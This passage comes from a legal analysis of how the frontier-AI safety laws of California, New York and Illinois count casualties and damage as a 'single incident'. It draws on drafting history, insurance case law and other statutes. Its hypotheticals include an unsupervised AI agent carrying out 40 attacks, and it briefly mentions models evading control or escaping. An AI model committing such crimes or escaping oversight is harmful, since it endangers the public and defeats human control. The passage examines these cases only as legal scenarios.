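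| (b) One group, over a year | 4 | 160 | 4 to 160 | 160 |
| (c) One unsupervised agent | 4 | 160 if it follows one plan | 160 if it works in one run | 160 |
| (d) One group, within an hour | 4, or 160 if timing joins the sites | 160 | 4 to 160 | 160 |

Under the cause reading, (b) and (d) have ranges because the count depends on how the group used the model. If the group prepared all 40 attacks in one long conversation, there would be one incident, but if it started a new conversation before each attack, there would be 40. An investigator would need the conversation logs to tell which happened.

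Variant (d) is difficult for the event reading because the attacks are close in time but not in place. A strict version requires closeness in both, so each site is a separate incident with four casualties. A looser version counts near-simultaneous strikes by one group as one attack, as many people would. A court might also group the sites by city. The result would then depend on whether any one city had at least 13 of the 40 sites, since 13 attacks are enough to pass 50 casualties.

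In variant (c), an order to "carry out these 40 attacks" supports counting them as one incident under both the scheme and the cause readings. If the agent chose a new target each week in response to new instructions, there might be no single plan or run, and the count would return to four.

### A real case: the June 2025 airfield attacks

Ukraine's drone operation of 1 June 2025, known as Spiderweb, shows how hard it can be to count incidents, although the AI laws would not apply to it because it was a wartime operation directed by people. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and had planned the operation for more than 18 months. Ukraine's security service named four airfields, some of them thousands of kilometers apart, and said that the drones hit 41 aircraft and caused about $7 billion in damage. Russia's defense ministry reported attacks in five regions but acknowledged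 burning aircraft in only two of them. U.S. officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit, about ten of which were destroyed.

Under the scheme reading, the operation was one incident, with one planner, one purpose and one day of attacks. Under the strict event reading, each airfield counts separately, which gives four or five incidents depending on whose list is right. The looser event reading might group the attacks into one incident because they happened on the same day, though the distances between the airfields make that harder to accept than for several sites in one city. The cause reading gives no clear answer, because it counts runs of model conduct and no frontier model is known to have carried out the operation.

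The choice between these readings may not matter for the property threshold, which a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage would meet. If Ukraine's $7 billion figure is right, even five separate incidents would average $1.4 billion each, so at least one must have exceeded $1 billion.

The lower U.S. count makes the outcome less certain. Scaling the damage to the number of aircraft hit gives a total of about $3.4 billion. If that were spread evenly over four airfields, each would have $850 million in damage, and none would exceed the threshold. If two airfields suffered nearly all of it, each would have about $1.7 billion, and both would exceed it. Under the scheme reading, the total exceeds the threshold in either case.

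These figures also depend on how one values the aircraft. Some of the bombers were Soviet-era models that Russia no longer builds, so their replacement cost could be far higher than their market value. The AI laws do not specify which measure to use, and for targets this expensive, the choice could matter as much as the number of incidents.

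## How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

The enacted laws contain no language that combines separate attacks into one incident, but several earlier drafts did. California drafts included "multiple related incidents" in 2024 and "scheme, or course of conduct" in 2025, and neither phrase reached the final text. Their removal counts against the scheme and cause readings, though how much depends on why they were dropped.

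The drafts belong to three bills. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then introduced SB 53. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still pending.

| Text | Threshold | Counting words | Causal words | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties (weapons) or $500 million in damage (cyberattacks, autonomous crime) | "Single incident or multiple related incidents", for cyberattacks only | "Used to enable" | The four weapon types; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; other grave threats |
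| SB 1047, later text | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, also $500 million in damage | "Cyberattack or series of cyberattacks"; none for other conduct | "Caused or materially enabled" | As above, with help in a crime added |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion | None | "Caused or materially enabled" | The four weapon types; crimes, or help in them, without meaningful human intervention |
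| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 casualties, or more than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Materially contribute" | The four weapon types; cyberattacks or help with them; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
| SB 53, September 2025, then New York and Illinois | More than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion | "Single incident" | "Materially contribute" | The present list |

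### SB 1047 and related incidents

The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". This suggests that "single incident" alone does not include a group of related attacks, since the drafters would otherwise have had no reason to add "or multiple related incidents". The wording comes from a different bill that never became law, but the same senator wrote both.

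The wording about single or related incidents applied only to cyberattacks. The draft set the same $500 million threshold for damage from crimes a model committed autonomously, but did not specify how many incidents could produce that damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), summarizes the same four kinds of harm without mentioning single or related incidents.

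A later text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaced the phrase with "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". It also let "mass casualties", which it did not define, satisfy the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It still did not limit autonomous crime to a single incident. In variant (c), where one unsupervised agent carries out 40 attacks, the 160 casualties would therefore have counted together, and the only dispute would have been whether 160 is "mass".

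SB 1047, the broadest of these texts, might have applied even to variant (a), in which 40 unconnected people get help from the model and attack separately. Its last category covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to those in its other categories, and did not require an autonomous model or one of the four weapon types. But a developer could have argued that the 40 bombings were separate harms, none comparable to a mass-casualty attack.

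Newsom's veto does not settle that dispute. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the message at length in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The quoted passages do not criticize the way the vetoed bill counted harm, so they give no reason to treat the veto as a rejection of "series".

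### New York's first text

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that the version passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" without mentioning an incident, single or otherwise. The definition required 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required that a large developer's use, storage or release of the model had caused or materially enabled the harm, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a crime that the model committed without meaningful human intervention.

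Under that text, the agent in variant (c) would have reached the threshold with its 25th attack, when total casualties reached 100. A single unsupervised attack with 60 casualties would have fallen short, but the present definition covers it. The present wording is therefore broader for a single medium-sized attack, though narrower for a long series of small ones.

The first RAISE text also covered more crimes than the present one. It applied to any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which should include deliberately burning down a warehouse. If an unsupervised agent burned down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses, the destruction would probably have met that definition, but it may not meet the present one, which does not list arson.

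Both this text and the later version of SB 1047 expressly covered conduct that would amount to "aiding and abetting" a crime, but the enacted laws do not. This weakens the argument that a chatbot's advice to a bomber is listed conduct because a human adviser could be guilty as an accomplice. Drafters who wanted to cover help with a crime could have used the earlier wording. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack", but the final version dropped "assist".

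### SB 53 in July 2025

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". It defined a dangerous capability as the model's capacity to do one of four things, which roughly match the present list of conduct but are broader.

This wording would have covered variant (c) with little dispute, because forty attacks by one agent under one plan are a scheme, and even without a plan they are probably a course of conduct. The casualties would have passed 100 with the 26th attack. Variant (b), in which one group of people carries out the attacks over a year, would also have passed the counting test, but it might well have failed the conduct test because people were in charge of the attacks.

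The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups objected that the definition listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct. In a letter reproduced in the committee's July analysis, they called the definition "contradictory" and complained that this wording was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill".

The coalition made other requests in the same part of the letter, and the enacted text suggests that the drafters took them seriously. The coalition wanted to exclude publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions and, apparently, federal operations (the letter has "federation operation"), and the final definition has an exclusion for each. It also objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention". The final text drops the first and replaces the second with the much stricter "no meaningful human oversight,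 intervention, or supervision". However, the final text still includes extortion, theft by false pretense and unsupervised cyberattacks, which the coalition wanted removed.

### When the words disappeared

The counting words were in SB 53 on 8 July but had been removed by 5 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, lists three amendments in that period: on 17 July after the committee hearing, on 2 September after the bill left the Appropriations Committee, and on 5 September on the Assembly floor.

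Of the three possible dates for the change, 5 September is the most likely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the drafters had merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk since the July hearing. This required them to rewrite the sentence that contained "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also said at the start of the 11 September hearing that the bill "was substantially amended on the Assembly floor" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). This evidence is circumstantial and does not exclude the two earlier dates.

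The date when the counting words were removed matters because the casualty threshold changed too. The amendments that Wiener agreed to at the July hearing lowered it from 100 to 50 and added murder and assault to the named crimes. If the counting words were removed at the same time, on 17 July, the two changes could have been a trade in which the bill required fewer casualties but they all had to come from one incident. If the words were removed on 5 September, that was more likely a concession to the bill's opponents.

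Neither committee analysis gives a reason for the deletion. According to the September analysis, amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It lists 13 changes, including the removal of outside audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The closest item, "narrowing and refining various definitions", could include this deletion but does not mention it. In its September letter, as the committee quotes it, the coalition no longer objects to the definition of catastrophic risk.

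### How much the deletion proves

When a legislature removes words from a bill before passing it, courts often infer that it rejected what those words would have done. The Supreme Court of California is willing to look at this kind of evidence, as it did in *Renee J.*

The inference is fairly strong here because the scheme reading would restore what the deleted words covered. Committee members also had the coalition's claim, reported in the July analysis, that those words widened the bill. If "single incident" still covers every attack under one plan, the amendment changed almost nothing, and the opponents' objection is as valid as it was in July.

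The deletion also weakens the cause reading, on which all the harm from one run of model conduct forms a single incident, because a run of conduct is very close to a "course of conduct". In variant (c), a lawyer who wants to join the agent's 40 attacks has to argue that they are one incident for some reason other than being one course of conduct. That is still possible, especially if the agent acted on one instruction, but it's harder than it looks from the final text alone.

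There are several reasons for caution:

- The drafters may have thought the words redundant. The coalition called the list contradictory as well as too broad, and deleting two of the three terms would have been an easy way to tidy it up.
- The deletion was part of a large package. Legislators who voted for the September text may have cared about audits, penalties and the $500 million revenue test, and may never have noticed the change in counting.
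- The drafters kept "theft by false pretense", which fits a "scheme" much better than a strict single incident. Perhaps they overlooked the mismatch, or perhaps they thought that "single incident" was flexible enough to cover a fraud.

The redundancy argument seems the weakest of these, because SB 1047 had already listed a single incident and multiple related incidents as alternatives. A drafter might still have cut the extra words in the belief that one incident could include a whole scheme. The package argument is better, because both committee analyses state that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define the types of risks", even though the RAISE Act had no incident limit then. The committee's staff probably carried that sentence over from July to September without rechecking it, but they evidently did not regard the wording on the number of incidents as a major difference between the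 bills.

A court can infer that a scheme is no longer enough by itself to make several attacks a single incident, and still leave open how close together two attacks must be. One can still argue that the near-simultaneous strikes in variant (d) are a single incident without relying on the deleted words.

The drafting history is good but not conclusive evidence for the event reading, which California courts would likely adopt for attacks on separate days. A court faced with a billion-dollar fraud by an AI agent might well find a way to avoid that reading.

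### What the committee thought the limit applied to

The same analyses help show whether the single-incident requirement applies to casualties or only to property damage. The committee's September analysis lists casualties and property damage as separate points and then continues, "Such harm must arise from a single incident". The July analysis has the same structure, with the longer counting phrase in that place.

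The committee analysis is much better evidence than the commas in law firms' summaries, because legislators had it before they voted. It applies the limit to both harms. It does not bind a court, and committee staff can misread a bill, but it makes the property-only reading hard to defend in California.

The September analysis also describes the requirement as a single incident "in which a frontier model does" one of the listed things, while the statute uses the looser word "involving". If the model's conduct has to happen within the incident, a later attack by people it helped months before would not qualify by itself. That would make the weapons limb harder to meet, because the help and the release of the weapon are often far apart in time. The phrase is probably a casual paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what the statute requires.

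### The legislative findings

SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. The examples come from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its June 2025 report described evidence for these risks as "unclear but growing", according to a letter from the bill's supporters quoted in the committee's July analysis.

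The findings do not mention conventional attacks, and neither did those of SB 1047, which mentioned weapons of mass destruction and "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities". The newer findings introduce their three examples with "including", so the list is not complete. Still, the omission fits the committee's explanation that the bill followed the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. People could learn to make bombs long before chatbots existed, so help with ordinary explosives was an unlikely priority, though a model that makes such attacks much easier would also add marginal risk.

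The findings are less helpful on how to count incidents. Biological attacks fit the reading of an incident as a single event, but hacking and loss of control fit it less well, because a hacking campaign can hit hundreds of companies over several months and an escaped model could cause harm in many places before anyone stopped it. A strict limit to one event would be a strange choice if the legislature wanted to cover those dangers fully.

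The July bill also contained the sentence with the three examples, next to "scheme, or course of conduct", so the legislature's stated concerns do not explain why it later cut those words. In the findings of that version, the legislature accepted that the law would leave gaps, acknowledging that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A court could take this as a sign that the drafters preferred a narrow law they could extend later, although the passage is about which developers to cover rather than which harms.

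### Do New York and Illinois inherit this history?

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition without going through the amendments that produced it. When one state copies another's statute, courts often presume that it also accepted the original state's settled case law, but California had no case law on "single incident" for New York to accept. A California committee analysis is much weaker evidence of what New York legislators meant, particularly if they never read it.

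A New York court could still consult the California drafts as background, since they are the best available explanation of where the words came from. The two legislatures also presumably chose matching definitions so that developers would face the same test in both states. If California's courts adopted the event reading, partly because of the deletion, a different reading in New York would defeat that purpose. But this is a stronger reason for New York courts to follow California's eventual rulings than to rely on its drafting history.

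New York's history is stronger evidence in one respect, because the 2026 replacement changed a law rather than a draft. AGORA lists the first RAISE text as enacted on 19 December 2025. The legislature replaced its definition, which had no incident limit, with one that requires a single incident. If casualties from unrelated attacks could still be added together, the new limit would have no effect on how casualties are counted. This is a good argument against treating the model's release as the incident, and against applying the limit only to property damage.

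New York's change in wording does not help much in choosing between the event and scheme readings, because "single incident" would have some effect under either. The text New York replaced never included "scheme, or course of conduct", so New York cannot have rejected those words as California did. New York also replaced the whole article at once, and its legislators may have wanted California's law as a whole without considering how attacks are counted under it.

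The argument is weakest in Illinois, because its act has no findings and its legislature adopted wording that was already law in California. Although the two states' definitions are the same, an Illinois court that wanted to treat several attacks under one plan as a single incident would face less contrary drafting history than a California court would.

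## How other laws decide whether events are one or many

No court has interpreted "single incident" in the AI laws, but judges have considered a similar question in insurance cases for decades. Many policies set a payment limit or a deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder pays) for each "occurrence", so the number of occurrences can determine who pays millions of dollars.

### California: a common cause

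California's leading property insurance case is the Court of Appeal's *EOTT Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (1996). Truck drivers stole $1.5 million worth of diesel fuel from a depot in 653 thefts over 11 months by disabling the meters partway through filling their tanks. The policy had a $100,000 deductible per occurrence, and no single theft exceeded it, so the insurer would owe nothing if each theft counted as a separate occurrence.

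The policy did not define "occurrence" for property losses. The insurer cited dictionaries that equate it with an "incident" or "event", and argued that neither word could cover 653 thefts by different drivers. The court held that the thefts were one occurrence if an organized scheme caused them all, and sent the case back for a trial on whether such a scheme existed.

If "incident" works the same way, *EOTT* supports the scheme reading. The 160 casualties would count together in variant (b), where one group attacks over a year, and in variant (c) if the unsupervised agent followed one plan. The unconnected attackers in variant (a) would still cause 40 separate incidents. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, made the same distinction when two employees independently stole from their employer. It counted two occurrences but said that a group conspiring to steal would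 have caused one.

*EOTT* also relied on product cases that could support the argument that a model's release is the incident. In one, a manufacturer failed to warn customers about the limits of its plaster, and the resulting damage to 28 homes counted as a single occurrence. By analogy, one failure to safeguard a model might make even the attacks in variant (a) a single incident, although the plaster case involved no criminal act between the manufacturer's failure and the damage.

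A later decision limits how broad a common cause can be. In the California Court of Appeal's *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc.* (2024), burglars broke into two vaults at an Oakland cannabis business about 40 minutes apart and emptied them during the unrest after George Floyd's murder. The insurer argued that the unrest was the single cause. The court rejected that cause as too broad and required one "so closely linked in time and space" that an average person would see a single event. The burglary met this test because the thieves appeared to be working together in one building on one night.

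*Apex* followed *EOTT*, but the two are hard to reconcile because thefts over 11 months are not close in time. For variant (b), *EOTT* alone suggests one incident and *Apex* suggests 40. *Apex* also describes a case in which a man set fires at four courthouses, three of them within about an hour, and a federal court counted four occurrences. That case doesn't settle variant (d), where one group strikes 40 sites within an hour, because there was no evidence of a common plan and the policy combined losses within 72 hours only for earthquakes and floods. But it weakens the argument that timing alone makes the strikes one incident.

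### New York: one "unfortunate event"

New York's highest court took a narrower approach in *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company* (2007). Many people had sued General Electric over exposure to asbestos insulation in its turbines. The company wanted to group their claims into one occurrence because its excess insurance paid only above a limit that applied to each occurrence. The court held that each claim was a separate occurrence because each person had a different history of exposure, as Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure* explains.

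Under New York's "unfortunate event" test, courts consider whether the incidents have a "close temporal and spatial relationship" and whether they belong to the same chain of causes, "without intervening agents or factors", as quoted in Gibbons Law Alert's *New York Appeals Court Allows Grouping of Claims to Avoid Individual Deductibles*. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the decision was unanimous and still allows courts to group claims in some cases.

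Variant (a) clearly fails this test, because each attacker is an intervening agent between the model's help and the injuries. Variants (b) and (c) probably fail as well, since their attacks are spread over a year. The attacks in variant (d) are close together in time but not in place. In the 1959 case that the test comes from, walls in two adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart in the same rainstorm, and the court counted two accidents. Nobody had planned those collapses, though, so a court could still treat coordinated strikes as one event.

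Identical AI statutes could therefore produce different results in different states. If each state's courts borrowed the test from their own insurance law, and California's followed *EOTT* without the *Apex* limit, variant (c) would count as one incident with 160 casualties in California and 40 incidents with four casualties each in New York. A developer would then have to plan for the campaign as a catastrophic risk only under California's law.

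This split is possible but unlikely. *Apex* brings California law closer to New York's, and the legislature's deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 counts against the broad reading in California. The warning in *Apex* about "limitless bundling" of injuries comes from a 2009 Illinois Supreme Court decision, so Illinois courts would probably also hesitate to group distant attacks together.

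In the insurance cases, courts often use "incident" for the smaller events that may or may not add up to one occurrence. *EOTT* refers to "twenty-eight incidents" of plaster damage that made one occurrence, *Apex* to 653 "pumping incidents", and New York's test to the relationship between "incidents". This usage suggests that a single incident is narrower than a single occurrence, although the judges were not defining the word. A court could therefore accept *EOTT* in full and still find 40 incidents in variant (c).

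### The World Trade Center

The best-known dispute of this kind followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when two hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center's towers about 17 minutes apart, as Derrington recounts in *Occurrences*. Silverstein Properties had leased the complex that summer and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. The loss was far larger, so the insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

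Only one of about two dozen insurers had issued a final policy by the day of the attacks. The courts had to work out which terms each of the others had provisionally accepted, and those terms differed. The first appeal, *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003, reproduced by OpenJurist), shows how much turned on the wording:

- Three insurers had accepted a broker's form that defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", regardless of time or area. The court held that the attacks were one occurrence under this definition, and no jury was needed.
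- Travelers had used its own form, which did not define the word. The court found no settled meaning in New York law and left the question to a jury. Jurors could reasonably find two occurrences, one for each plane, or one "single, continuous, planned event".

In 2004, one jury found that the World Trade Center attacks were two events for nine insurers, and another found that they were one event for the others. An appeals court upheld both verdicts because the insurers had different terms, as PropertyCasualty360's *Appeals Court Upholds Different WTC Verdicts* (2006) reports. Claims Journal (2006) puts Silverstein's entitlement at about $4.6 billion.

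Like the Travelers form, the AI laws leave the key word undefined. Under the broker's definition, even variant (a) might count as one incident, since 40 people getting similar help from one model could be a "series of similar causes". But the comparison is not exact, because the jury in Travelers had to decide what two companies had meant in their negotiations, whereas a judge decides what a statute means. Two juries therefore could not simply give "single incident" different meanings.

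### The limits of the insurance cases

The main objection to using any of these cases is that they interpret insurance contracts, which allocate losses and which courts often read in the policyholder's favor when the wording is unclear. The AI laws define a regulatory duty and have no policyholder to protect.

Courts applying Florida law have counted shootings both ways, each time in the policyholder's favor. In *Koikos v. Travelers* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court counted the shooting of two people at a restaurant as two occurrences, which gave the policyholder more coverage. In *Sheriff of Broward County v. Evanston Insurance Company* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit counted the 2018 Parkland high school shooting, which killed 17 people, as one occurrence. The policyholder, a sheriff facing 60 lawsuits, had wanted a single occurrence so that he would pay only one retention, which works like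 a deductible. According to Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Parkland Mass Shooting Constitutes A Single “Occurrence”* (2025), the court read *Koikos* as holding only that "occurrence" was ambiguous, and then resolved the ambiguity in the sheriff's favor.

The *EOTT* court remarked in a footnote that the insurer would "most certainly" have argued for a single loss if each theft had exceeded the deductible and the total had exceeded the policy limit.

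The AI laws have no equally simple tie-breaker. A developer could ask a court to read a law narrowly because it carries penalties, while an attorney general could ask the court to read it broadly because it protects public safety. The insurance cases still show what the words can mean and which facts judges find relevant, but they can't settle whether a series of attacks counts as one incident or many under the AI laws.

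A better comparison is *Barnett v. Department of Financial Services*, a 2020 Florida Supreme Court decision interpreting a statute. A man had shot his estranged wife and five children, and only one child survived. The children's families sued the state's child-welfare agency for failing to act on earlier warnings. The statute capped the state's payments at $200,000 for all claims "arising out of the same incident or occurrence".

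The court decided that the incident was the shooting, not the agency's negligence. The legislature had used other words, such as "act or omission", for the agency's own conduct, and the dictionary definitions of "incident" fitted the event that caused the injuries much better than a failure to investigate. The court treated the shooting as one incident rather than one per victim, because people ordinarily talk about such an attack as a single event. It found the insurance cases "unhelpful and unpersuasive".

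A developer whose model helped a bomber is somewhat like the agency, because its earlier conduct made someone else's attack possible. The AI definition also separates the developer's conduct from the incident. Under *Barnett*, then, the incident would be the attack and not the model's release, which weakens the broadest argument for counting the attacks in variant (a) as one incident. The case is less helpful for variant (c), where the model carries out the attacks itself. But the court did say that arrests made more than a month apart in an earlier Florida case could only reasonably be seen as separate events.

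*Barnett* also involved a rule for resolving unclear wording, because Florida courts narrowly interpret laws that allow suits against the state. The court said it would have reached the same result from the ordinary meaning alone, so this is a smaller problem than in the insurance cases. *Barnett* is still a Florida decision, and courts in California, New York and Illinois can ignore it.

### Statutes that count events

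In a 2012 law on federal help with investigations of violent crime, Congress defined "mass killings" as "3 or more killings in a single incident" (Krouse and Richardson 2015, *Mass Murder with Firearms*). The law does not define "single incident" either. But another federal provision defines "serial killings" as a series of three or more killings with signs of the same killer. Congress apparently saw a need for different wording when the deaths happen on separate occasions, which supports the event reading.

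The FBI's practice also fits that reading. The bureau reports on "active shooter incidents" that meet the mass-killing standard. The Congressional Research Service explains that such an incident must be ongoing, so that a response could still affect the outcome. An attack that police might interrupt lasts minutes or hours rather than a year.

US securities regulators have taken the opposite approach to cyber incidents. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident, defined as an unauthorized occurrence or "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The Commission had first proposed a separate rule for adding up small incidents, but replaced it with the reference to a series in the definition.

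The Commission's explanation of the rule gives two examples of related occurrences. In the first, one attacker makes many small attacks on the same company, which resembles variants (b) and (c). In the second, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability, which is close to variant (a) if one treats the model as the shared vulnerability. An AI law with this wording might count all 160 casualties in every variant. A lawyer could argue that the rule shows how naturally "incident" can include a series, but the Commission evidently thought it had to say so explicitly.

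Federal terrorism insurance combines a loss threshold for each act with a threshold for the year's total. The Treasury can certify an act of terrorism for the program only if it causes more than $5 million in insured losses (Claims Journal, 2003). The government then shares the cost only if certified acts cause more than $200 million in insured losses in a calendar year. If each of the 40 attacks caused $6 million in insured losses, each could be certified, and the year's total of $240 million would be enough. At $4 million each, none could be certified, so none of the $160 million total would count toward the yearly threshold. The AI laws have only a threshold for each act.

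Private insurers wrote their own rule for grouping terrorist attacks. A standard form reproduced by the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America (2024) treats several incidents as one if they happen within 72 hours and appear to be coordinated or to share a purpose or leadership. Early versions of these forms had thresholds much like those in the AI laws. According to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin PC-50* (2002), liability insurers could exclude an attack if 50 or more people died or suffered serious injuries, or if related incidents within 72 hours caused more than $25 million in insured losses across the industry. Neither threshold applied to attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical materials.

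Under the 72-hour rule, all 40 attacks in variant (d) would count as one event. In variants (b) and (c), only attacks within the same three days would be grouped together. Even attacks by people who didn't know each other might be grouped if they happened within three days and shared a "related purpose", such as the same ideology. A similar sentence in the AI laws could have settled variant (d).

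### Small attacks in international law

International lawyers have a similar debate about when a state may use force in self-defense. The United Nations Charter permits this "if an armed attack occurs", and the International Court of Justice requires the attack to be fairly grave. The "accumulation of events" theory lets a state judge a series of small attacks together. Yoram Dinstein, in *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, accepts this if the attacks form a distinctive pattern. Otherwise an attacker could escape the rule by keeping each raid small, which is also the concern behind the scheme reading. Critics reply that states could save up minor grievances to justify a large war.

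The ICJ has discussed the theory without clearly adopting it. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States defended its 1987 attack on Iranian platforms by citing a missile strike on a tanker and a series of other incidents. The court found that "even taken cumulatively", the incidents were not a sufficiently grave armed attack. In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda relied on a series of rebel attacks launched from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court said that even if the attacks were "cumulative in character", they were not attributable to the Congolese state.

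Supporters of the theory point out that the court considered the combined effect in both cases, when it could have ruled this out. But the court may only have been assuming the theory for the sake of argument, since the claims failed anyway. *Armed Activities* also shows that attacks can be added together only if they have a common author, which would exclude variant (a) and include variants (b) and (c).

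This debate would have little influence on a state court. The Charter's phrase does not include "single", so it leaves more room for adding events together than the AI laws do.

### The four variants under each rule

The table gives the largest number of casualties each rule would probably count together if a court applied it to the AI definition. It assumes the attacks in variants (a) to (c) are spread evenly over the year, about nine days apart. Only variant (c) involves conduct that the definition lists, so the other columns test only the counting rules.

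| Rule | (a) Unconnected attackers | (b) One group, over a year | (c) One unsupervised agent | (d) One group, within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, *EOTT* alone | 4 | 160 | 160 if it follows one plan | 160 |
| California, with the *Apex* limit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 160 |
| New York's "unfortunate event" test | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 160 |
| Broker's form, World Trade Center | Up to 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
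| Florida, *Barnett* | 4 | Probably 4 | Probably 4 | 4 or 160 |
| Securities rule on cyber incidents | Up to 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 72-hour insurance rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| Accumulation of events | 4 | Up to 160 | Up to 160 | 160 |

In variant (c), the broker's form and the securities rule reach 160 because their drafters wrote "series" into the definition. *EOTT* reaches the same result without that word, but it relies on what a policyholder would reasonably expect, and nobody holds a policy under the AI laws. An attorney general would therefore find it hard to use these comparisons to join attacks that are days or weeks apart. The question is more open in variant (d), because even the rules that require closeness in time and place could treat coordinated strikes within an hour as one event.

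## What "materially contribute" requires

Even if a court counted all 160 casualties as one incident, the definition would still require the developer's handling of its model to "materially contribute" to them. The laws do not define that phrase. It is easy to apply in variant (c), where an unsupervised agent carries out the attacks, but much harder where a model only helps people who might have attacked anyway. The list of conduct already excludes most help with ordinary bombs and drones, but the causal question would still arise if a model helped with a chemical weapon or if a legislature widened the list.

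### Whose contribution, and to what

The contribution has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so there are two causal links to prove. The developer's activity must put the model within the attacker's reach, and the model must then contribute to the casualties. The first link is almost always present, since a model must be developed before anyone can misuse it. The word "storage" extends this link to a model stolen from the developer's servers before release. Most disputes would be about the second link.

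On the first link, a developer could argue that its deployment made no difference, because the attacker might have got the same help from a rival's model if the developer had kept its own private. The exclusion for public information weakens this argument. It applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on a rival's model to claim the exclusion. It would be odd if the same argument worked under the causal test.

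The contribution must also be to deaths, injuries or property damage, not just to the attackers' campaign. A model that drafted a statement for the attackers to publish the day after an attack would have helped them without contributing to any of that harm.

### Four possible standards

A court could choose among at least four meanings, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

- But-for cause: the casualties would not have happened without the model.
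- Substantial factor: the model played more than a trivial part in causing the casualties. This is California's usual test in injury cases, and it mostly gives the same results as the but-for test.
- Material contribution in the ordinary sense: the model gave the attackers significant help, whether or not they would have succeeded without it.
- Mere use: the attackers used the model at some point.

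| What the model did | But-for cause | Substantial factor | Material contribution | Mere use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a problem the attacker could not have solved otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gave decisive help that an accomplice also gave independently | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Saved the attacker weeks of study, without changing the attack | No | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
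| Translated a hotel booking | No | No | No | Yes |

Merely using a model cannot be enough, because the word "materially" would then have no effect. The exclusion for other software supports this reading. It excludes harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The drafters evidently thought that a model could be one cause of a harm without materially contributing to it.

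The text also gives little support for a strict but-for test, because it uses "contribute" where the earlier New York and California bills used "caused". The realistic readings are therefore the substantial-factor test and the ordinary meaning of "contribute". They differ mainly when the model did help but the attack would have happened anyway.

### California's substantial-factor test

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that reasonable people would say contributed to the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

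The instruction's notes make an exception for causes that operate at the same time and independently, when each would have been enough to cause the harm. If a model and a human accomplice both gave an attacker the same decisive correction, the help from one would not rule out the help from the other as a cause. The exception probably does not cover a manual that the attacker owned but never opened, because the manual could have contributed to the harm but did not.

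A small contribution can be enough. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a cause's contribution only has to be "more than negligible or theoretical". The family of Charles Rutherford, a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer, had sued Owens-Illinois, a maker of asbestos insulation. Rutherford had worked around many asbestos products and had smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30 years. The jury assigned 1.2 percent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, 2.5 percent to Rutherford and the rest to other manufacturers and employers.

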